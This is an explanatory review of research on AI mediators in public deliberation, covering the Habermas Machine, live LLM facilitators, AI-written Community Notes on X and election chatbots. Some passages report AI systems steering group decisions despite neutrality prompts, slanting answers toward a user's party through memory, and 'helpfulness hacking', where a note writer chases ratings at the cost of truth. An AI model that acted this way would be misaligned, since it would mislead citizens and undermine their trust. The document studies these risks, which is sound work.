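Stray and colleagues expect their rule to encourage accuracy anyway, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This is plausible when a falsehood hurts one side's case. For example, if opponents of the turbines know that a draft exaggerates the income from them, their approval should fall. But the rule doesn't protect against a false claim that both sides accept, and Stray and colleagues say its effect on accuracy still needs testing.

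Hall accepts that how neutral an answer seems doesn't show whether it is correct. He thinks models should set out the trade-offs when a question depends on values, and state the conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He gives the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 wouldn't say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society.

A council should therefore check each draft for faithfulness and accuracy before it asks residents to rate it.

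## Experiments with groups of people who deliberate

To study how a mediator affects a group, researchers randomly assign groups to an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. If the groups then behave differently, the mediator is the likely cause. These surveys can't show such effects because the people who rated answers in them never had to decide anything together.

### How the Habermas Machine works

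The best-known experiments of this kind tested the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 5,734 people in the UK. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. It acts as a caucus mediator, which means it collects each person's views privately and then makes a proposal, without the participants ever talking to one another.

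A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
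6. Each participant privately criticises the winner, and the machine writes revised statements that take the critiques into account.
7. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the new one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. The drafting model had further training on statements that earlier participants rated highly. The predicting model learned from participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score r for each participant, and the chance that she prefers statement X to statement Y is

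e^(r for X) / (e^(r for X) + e^(r for Y))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the rankings people gave. The scores therefore measure how much a participant is likely to agree with a statement, and the formula does not measure whether the statement is true.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats all the others wins. If none does, the rule compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is useful because a language model often drafts the same idea several times. In a later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the machine to how strongly people endorsed its statements.

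### How a false claim can win

Suppose five residents deliberate about the wind farm, and the machine considers three candidates:

- **A:** "We support the wind farm because the town needs the income and the clean electricity."
- **B:** "We would accept turbines at least two kilometres from any home, because turbine noise causes cancer."
- **C:** "We want the council to delay the wind farm until it has studied the effect on the landscape."

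The last two residents in the table believe the claim about cancer. The machine predicts these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter who wants the income | A | B | C |
| Supporter who wants clean electricity | A | C | B |
| Opponent who loves the ridge | C | B | A |
| Opponent who lives near the site | B | C | A |
| Undecided resident | B | A | C |

B beats A by three votes to two because both opponents and the undecided resident prefer it. It also beats C by three to two, with votes from the first supporter, the opponent near the site and the undecided resident. B therefore wins, although only two of the five people believe its reason. The first supporter accepts B because it still allows turbines, and the opponent who loves the ridge prefers it to unconditional support.

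The critiques might lead the machine to remove the error. If the second supporter writes that no good evidence links turbine noise to cancer, the machine can draft a version of B that keeps the distance but drops cancer as the reason. The three residents who don't believe the claim might prefer this version, and it would then win three to two. But if one more resident believed the claim, the original might win. The result depends on how many residents believe the claim, not on whether it is true.

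The group also needs someone who knows the evidence. If one resident in ten does, a random group of five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one such person.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and gave priority to combining opinions fairly. They suggest future versions could draw on vetted background material, or let participants add context to one another's factual claims.

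In this example, one wrong prediction about one person can turn a clear winner into a three-way tie. If the machine wrongly predicts that the first supporter prefers C to B, then C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, each by three to two. The participants' own rankings can correct some errors, but only among the statements they see. Tessler and colleagues warn that the machine may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence without anyone noticing.

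### Results against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison had no critique round. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This is good evidence that the machine can write a more acceptable statement than a motivated amateur, but it doesn't show how it would compare with an experienced mediator.

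A separate panel of 155 people, who took no part in the deliberation, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues summarise the panel's ratings as including higher perceived fairness. But the panel saw no significant difference when asked more directly whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions and whether it included the minority's view. These two results matter more than the 56% to a council interested in neutrality.

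The critique round helped. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a machine that was not given the critiques. Participants still preferred the statements that used the critiques.

### Whether groups became less divided

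The researchers measured division with an index of group agreement, which is the gap between the share of members who agree with a position and the share who disagree:

group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. After deliberating with the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. Since one person changing sides can raise the score by 40 points, this is like one person joining the majority in one of every five deliberations. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

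Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions didn't become less divided, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. However, an exploratory analysis found a similar change in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement. The process of privately collecting opinions and proposing a common statement may therefore cause the change, whoever writes the statement.

Less division isn't always an improvement. If the wind-farm group approved statement B, its members' views might move closer together because they became more worried about cancer.

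### The weight of minority views

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also asked whether the machine favoured the majority. They used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced the statement's position. In simplified form:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

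Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight w in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques it rose to 0.36. Suppose the majority's position is 0.8 and the minority's is 0.2, where 1 is full support for the wind farm. The first statement would be at about 0.63 and the revised one at about 0.58.

The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to critique it, and the machine then responds to those critiques. The result gives the minority more than proportional weight but less than equal weight, so whether it is neutral depends on the rule a council has chosen.

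This looks better than the coverage of minority opinions in ordinary summaries, but the machine had only about five opinions to combine, and the measure is different. It tracks how far a statement leans towards yes or no, not whether it includes a particular reason. A statement could move towards the opponents of the wind farm without mentioning the cost. The measure is also imprecise, since an opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

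### The test for bias in changed beliefs

The most realistic test was a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023. Its 200 members were representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Unlike a normal assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

In an exploratory analysis, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit didn't change.

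Such shifts could come from good arguments or from a slant in the machine's statements. The researchers calculated how often these statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If a slant were causing the shifts, groups that received more such statements should have moved further towards agreement. The researchers found no significant relationship (estimate 0.11, standard error 0.07, 95% range about −0.03 to 0.25).

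This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The range includes both zero and a relationship more than twice as strong as the estimate. The test compares groups that received different statements, so it could miss a slant that affected every group equally. It also relies on the same line between "agree" and "disagree", so it could miss softened language or an omitted objection.

### A facilitator with real money at stake

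The Habermas Machine writes to people who never meet. A facilitator in a live discussion has more ways to affect a decision, because it can choose what to repeat and when to interrupt. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two experiments at Google DeepMind with 879 participants (846 different people, because some took part twice).

Groups of three discussed how to divide a donation among three charities. Each member chose a split before and after a five-minute text chat. Each group did this three times with different charities. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results and gave more weight to groups that agreed more closely, so participants had a reason to look for agreement.

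The smaller experiment compared three models as facilitators. The larger one, with 675 participants, compared two Gemini facilitators with no facilitator. One Gemini facilitator mainly summarised, while the other looked for problems, such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and intervened when it found one.

| Question | Status | Result in the larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Did a facilitator increase consensus? | Planned main outcome | No significant gain |
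| Did people prefer having a facilitator? | Planned | Yes |
| Did members take part more equally? | Planned question, exploratory analysis | No clear change |
| Did the money go to different charities? | Exploratory | Yes, by up to 5.5 percentage points |

Consensus rose by 28.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 in those with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 in those with the intervening one. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small difference. But at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in full agreement, which left little room for improvement. There would probably be more room in a dispute over a wind farm.

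### How the facilitator steered

The largest shift was in the share given to the Global Fund for Women. It was 5.5 percentage points lower in groups with the intervening facilitator than in groups without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower in groups with the summarising one. The researchers hadn't planned to look for this, and nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 comparisons. Correcting for that number lowers the usual 5% threshold to about 0.3%. The reported probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 0.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the exact size still needs to be confirmed in a study designed to measure it.

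Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more influence by repeating them. For example, in one transcript from the smaller experiment, a participant proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity but offered to change. The facilitator restated both options and pointed out that the second would leave the orphans with nothing. After the first participant said that 50% each would also be fine, the facilitator asked the others several times whether they accepted that split. They agreed, so no money went to housing for orphans.

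The facilitator also asked if anyone wanted to keep a share for the orphans, and the group might have reached the same result on its own, so a single transcript can't prove the explanation. But the risk is plausible. If one resident at a wind-farm meeting suggests four turbines and the facilitator repeats that number in every summary, the discussion may settle near four even if the facilitator never recommends it.

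The prompts for both Gemini facilitators in the larger experiment described them as neutral and told them not to introduce ideas of their own, but this didn't prevent the shift in allocations. We don't know which allocation was right, so the shift doesn't show that the facilitator made the decisions worse.

### Feeling included

In the chat records, messages were split about as unequally among the three members with a facilitator as without one, although many participants praised the facilitators in their comments for making sure that everyone was heard. People also wrote slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15. In the smaller experiment, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

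Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The number of messages is only a rough measure of inclusion, since a quiet member may write one decisive message. But participants also didn't report feeling more heard with a facilitator. Immediately after each discussion, they rated how heard they felt on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. When they looked back at the end, they still preferred the facilitated discussions.

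### When a group has a right answer

Hidden-profile tasks can show whether a facilitator helps a group get its facts right, which the charity experiments can't do because nobody can say what the correct donation was. In these tasks, each member of a group receives some information that the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups a task of this kind, choosing a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator led members to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decisions.

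A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. A GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. It wasn't given the candidates' ratings or the right answer. The best candidate was the unanimous choice of 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the facilitator, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote to each member privately.

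Greater agreement alone may explain part of this gain, because facilitated groups were more often unanimous and a group counted as correct only if all three members made the right choice. But members also revealed more private facts about the best candidate when the facilitator wrote to the whole group, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7. The contrast with the earlier study could come from the newer model, the smaller groups or the added counterarguments, but neither experiment separates these causes.

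For the wind-farm group, a facilitator like this could draw out a quiet resident who knows that the claim about cancer is false, but it couldn't help if nobody knew. It could also present a poor argument as a serious alternative, since it argues against early agreement whether or not the agreement is right.

### Helping one person at a time

An earlier approach helps people express themselves without intervening in the group's decision. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three ways to rephrase a message before sending it. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and the third was more polite. The writer could choose one, edit it or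 keep the original, and people accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

The suggestions mainly benefited the other person in the conversation. Partners of those who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case. The second gain was about 6 points in the longest chats. People who received the suggestions also became more respectful of opponents but didn't rate the conversation higher. The AI caused no extra change in views on guns. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

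The rephrased messages stayed on the same topics but contained more hedges and more agreement. A summary that changed a resident's comment in this way would soften it, but here the writer saw each change and could refuse it.

AI can also help before a discussion begins. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Some first talked through their views with a chatbot instructed not to direct them. Their later discussions scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a quality index than those of people who reflected alone, and 0.31 higher than those of people who did not reflect at all. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. A chatbot used only before the discussion can't repeat one side's proposal during it, but it could still influence people in private.

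### What satisfaction can show about neutrality

Participants are the best judges of whether a statement expresses their views and whether the process treated them with respect. If one side is much less satisfied than the other, the mediator may well have treated it unfairly. Organisers will see such a gap only if they report each side's satisfaction separately. If 90% of 60 supporters are satisfied but only 50% of 40 opponents are, overall satisfaction is still a respectable 74%.

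Equal satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the mediator was neutral, because participants don't know what they would have decided without it. The people who gave less to the Global Fund for Women saw only their own discussion, so they had no way to notice the shift. The researchers found it only by comparing many groups.

That comparison requires more people than most towns could recruit. Suppose the shares that different groups give to an option have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points, a researcher needs about

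2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 5.5)² ≈ 117

groups with the mediator and another 117 without it. In groups of three, that is about 700 people. The developer or a body that serves many councils would have to run such a test, ideally before any town uses the mediator, and should decide in advance which shifts to look for.

Satisfaction, like approval ratings, can't show that a statement is faithful or accurate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that several critics of the Habermas Machine argue that endorsement isn't enough, and that people must be able to trace, contest and change how the system represents them. That would be harder under the approach in *Habermolt* (2026), where AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time. A resident who hadn't followed the discussion would have even less basis for judging it.

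People may also behave differently when a decision affects them. Tessler and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine assumes participants give their sincere opinions, and that they could learn to misstate them to influence the result. An opponent of the wind farm might say she rejects any turbines when she would accept four. If the tactic worked, she would probably be very satisfied with the mediator even though she had misled it.

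## Mediating models in real use

People in an experiment read a mediator's text because the researchers ask them to, but on a public platform nobody has to read it, and anyone who rates it has volunteered. The largest body of evidence from public platforms comes from Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write context notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X has let AI write notes since September 2025, but only people may rate them.

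### How the bridging rule works

X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. This way of selecting content is called bridging. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the formula at the core of the rule, which predicts the rating that person u gives to note n:

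predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, i_u is how generous this rater is, i_n is the note's helpfulness score, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's lean. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, not party membership, but these viewpoints closely match left and right. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note generally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a lean between −0.5 and 0.5.

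Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −0.5) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = 0.5) judge two notes about a wind farm. We set μ and i_u to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Note | Left's average | Right's average | Plain average | Score i_n | Lean f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Note A has the higher plain average because its supporters outnumber its critics. But i_n is the rating the formula predicts from someone midway between the two camps, so the larger camp's size raises it little. Note A also leans too far toward one camp to qualify, so X would publish only Note B.

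X's method for choosing notes is close to neutrality as balanced approval, except that it sets a minimum standard and selects nothing when no note meets it. X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes. The formula has no term for truth, so even an incorrect note qualifies if both camps find it helpful.

### A writer built by researchers

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the first test of an AI note writer on the live platform. The writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it as misleading. Grok 4 Fast then searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. It also checked the post's author and replies to avoid treating a joke as a false claim.

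OpenAI's GPT-5-mini used this evidence to decide whether to write anything. It declined 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The 6.9% figure is a rare measurement of how often a mediating model abstains in real use.

Each finished note went through three filters, which checked that its links worked, that it was short enough, and that it addressed the post's claims without opinionated wording. For the last check, Li and Bakker used ClaimOpinion, a small model that X provides. None of the filters compared the note with the pages it cited, so a false sentence with a working link could pass all three.

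From November 2025 to January 2026, the writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 people, and their estimates give the following average ratings:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
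| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher, but the gain on the right is so small that it may be due to chance. The gap between left and right grew from about 0.03 for human notes to 0.11 for AI notes. The AI notes would still rank higher under the formula of Stray and colleagues, because both sides rated them at least as high as the human notes. A council that wanted equal approval above all might prefer the human notes.

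The advantage also shrank towards both extremes. When Li and Bakker treated viewpoint as a continuous scale, their estimates implied that the advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right but only at about −1.0 on the left. The choice of sources may be one reason for this difference. The AI notes often cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes, while the human notes cited posts on X more than four times as often as the AI notes did.

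Raters can tag the reasons for their verdicts. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources than other notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and critics less often called AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But critics more often said that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), frequently because the AI had corrected a joke or a personal opinion. A mediator could make the same mistake in a town consultation by correcting a comment such as "these turbines will be the death of me".

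The AI notes did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. They had little or no advantage on posts containing AI-generated images or video, which the AI note writer had no special tools to detect.

### Why fewer of the AI notes appeared

Despite these ratings, X published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts that received both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes stay visible for longer, so the typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22.

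The number of ratings matters because X's formula pulls every score towards zero until enough ratings accumulate. Laprevotte calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k real ratings, and r is their average after allowing for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, then

score = r × k / (k + 9)

Suppose two notes are equally good, each with an r of 0.5. The one with 51 ratings scores 0.43 and can appear, while the one with 22 ratings scores 0.35 and can't. The AI notes' lower publication rate is therefore poor evidence that they were worse.

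Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which removed differences in who saw each note. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Only 13,721 ratings remained, and it was no longer clear whether AI or human notes had the higher publication rate.

A simpler check suggests the AI notes' advantage is real but small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties. In the rest, people preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

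Li and Bakker tested only their own AI writer, so another team's could do better or worse. They also excluded notes from other AI writers, which were by then an important part of the competition.

### X's own writer

The largest of those writers now belongs to the company that runs Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026) describes how that writer works and measures its output over four weeks in June. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI.

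| Share of the total on X, June 2026 | The company's AI writer |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes published | 52% |
| Views of published notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

Before running an AI writer, an outside developer must pass a test based on the writer's latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes need working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must score well on ClaimOpinion. The writer's daily limit then depends on the number of its notes that are published, minus the number that raters reject, as a share of all its notes. A writer with a share of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 32 eventually published notes for rating.

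The company's writer follows the same rules and submits notes on only a small share of posts. In June, 682,889 posts appeared in its largest feed. One model discarded most of them as unlikely to earn a published note, leaving 116,649. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 of those and, after further filtering, submitted notes on 8,981. X published the writer's notes on 946 posts.

Most of the filters predict whether people will like a note. Only posts with pictures or video get anything close to a check against sources. A model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, and if the note says a picture is out of context, the same picture must appear in the source.

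As ratings arrive on a submitted note, another model deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few early raters can get a correct note deleted before most people have a chance to judge it.

X has published 86% more notes per day since AI writers joined. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note from a person, which suggests that AI extended coverage. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But some people might have written a note if the AI had not been faster, and Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that volunteers could lose motivation as AI took over the writing. The June figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

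One company writes more than half of the published notes. This is a concern even though people still decide which notes appear, because raters can only choose among notes that someone has written. Miller and colleagues reduce this concern by publishing the AI writer's code and prompts. Human volunteers also remain free to write about anything, and they cover many posts that AI misses, since 30% of posts with a published note had no AI note.

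### Whether the notes are accurate

Li and Bakker judge success by ratings, and so does the company. Li and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the company's 2026 account, had already identified the main danger of doing so, which they call "helpfulness hacking". A writer that learns to earn high ratings may produce notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. This warning is more relevant now that the company trains one of its note-writing models on what people previously found helpful.

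Miller and colleagues cite an encouraging 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates X's AI writers and covers a subject with unusually good sources, so it can't show whether AI notes about a local planning dispute or last night's debate are equally reliable.

The tags are only weak evidence of accuracy. Among raters who gave a note less than full marks, 24.0% called the AI notes incorrect and 22.6% called the human notes incorrect, a difference that chance could easily explain. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and a more neutral tone, but they didn't find fewer factual errors in them. Many raters probably never opened the sources.

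A direct check would draw published notes at random, hide who wrote them, and have experts compare every claim with the best evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI notes are wrong 6% of the time when human notes are wrong 3% of the time, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745

notes of each kind. The company's writer had notes published on about 3,600 posts in the four weeks of June, so supply would not be a problem. The expense would be the experts' time.

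### The consultation in Bowling Green

Community Notes deal with one post at a time, but AI has also been used to summarise a whole community's views. The best-known case was in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Local leaders there expect the surrounding county's population to double in 25 years, and from 14 February to 17 March 2025 they asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the area what they wanted for its future.

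Nearly 8,000 residents took part on Polis and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. Volunteers had recruited them through churches, mosques and community spaces, using material in several languages. The design studio Polygraph then used Jigsaw's library to sort and summarise the ideas, and published the results as an interactive report.

Jigsaw surveyed local leaders afterwards. Of those who answered, 90% said they better understood what the community wanted, and they estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of reading. Within a month, officials including the dean of a local college had begun planning action based on it.

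These results show that an impressive number of people took part and that leaders found the report useful, but they give little evidence of whether the report was accurate. A leader who saves 28 days by not reading the comments has no way to notice a missing objection or an invented demand. Jigsaw's guide gives neither the number of leaders who answered nor an error rate for the report. Jigsaw also asked residents whether they felt heard, but the guide leaves out their answers, so readers can't compare the satisfaction of people on opposing sides.

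Someone with the comments and the report could still estimate an error rate. If two people checked 300 randomly chosen claims and found 12 unsupported, the estimated rate would be 4%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. To catch omissions, they would also need to check whether a few hundred of the comments appear in the report.

The million votes protect the report's points of agreement and disagreement because the library selects those points by vote count. But the voters were volunteers, so their views may differ from those of the county as a whole.

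### Chatbots that remember the voter

Many chatbots explained politics to voters during the US midterm elections of November 2026. Most audits of such chatbots send questions through a developer API, with no user history. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton instead tested the accounts that people use.

In the four days before the vote, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension sent each question four times from the user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

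Two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers used memory. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers had to subtract this ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

This effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If the shift is equally large for both parties, memory would move a Democrat's and a Republican's answers to the same question about 0.2 standard deviations further apart.

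That is a small effect, and the results are preliminary. Some individual answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. But the researchers selected this example, and two answers can differ by chance.

The slant was subtle, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The difference came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have been recommending candidates, so the rate of recommendations may depend on the chatbot and the question.

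The audit may also underestimate the total effect of personalisation. With memory off, a model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location, and the comparison can't detect any effect those have. On the other hand, only language models judged the slant, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation could partly reflect how those models tend to judge.

Even a small shift in a mediator's answers means that neighbours read different explanations of a party's position while thinking they have read the same one. A council that offers residents a chatbot about the wind farm should turn memory off and check that accounts with different histories get matching answers.

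### Partisan sites posing as local news

A chatbot that searches the web also depends on what others have published. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions that involved 12 partisan sites made to look like local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* in September 2026.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers cited at least one partisan news site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. The citation rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would give a margin of error of up to 20 points either way, so the ranking of chatbots with similar rates means little.

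NewsGuard built its prompts around sites it already knew about, so the 48% is not the rate for ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside chatbots. The missing labels are the stronger finding, because even if these sites rarely appear in everyday answers, a voter who sees one will almost never learn who runs it.

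Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the test included six of each. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period. A chatbot that picks pages only by relevance would more often cite whichever side publishes more, so its answers could favor that side even if its selection method is neutral.

Two other tests found that the problem isn't confined to one party. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT picked up a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited at least one of the network's articles in 19 responses, about half of the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all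 about the same Democratic candidate. When asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and cited the Beacon.

The other test concerned the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide run by one man. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes him as right-wing and quotes The Washington Post's finding that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofit groups but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests, so an audit that passed Claude in the first round would soon have been out of date.

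These sites may succeed without corrupting a model, because nobody else has written about the subject. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a small peer-reviewed study of chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked sites, found little evidence of deliberate manipulation and attributed such citations to gaps in credible information. A race for one House seat or a wind farm near a small town can easily leave such a gap. If the mediator searches the web, the developer or an opponent could fill the gap with a dozen articles on a site that looks like the local paper. Restricting the mediator to a closed list of sources would keep it from using those articles.

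Bad sources are only one cause of error. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports that a later review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots found basic errors at rates as high as 48%. That figure matches NewsGuard's but measures something different.

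People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though the search engines had an easier test to pass. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or didn't challenge a false premise, whereas a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page was false. The comparison is rough because these criteria differ.

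New falsehoods may be harder for a model to avoid repeating. On 20 October, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the video.

### What laboratory tests leave out

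In a laboratory, researchers can show a text to every reader immediately, but on X a correct note can arrive too late to matter. Laprevotte reports that published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. He also examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main conditions except for the minimum score. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no ratings after the first day from people whose ratings count.

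Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support and weaker opposition than several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule would have published 35,945 extra notes but missed about a quarter of the notes X did publish. A sample of raters judged the extra notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule selected. Faster publication is a benefit, but these ratings don't show whether the extra notes are accurate.

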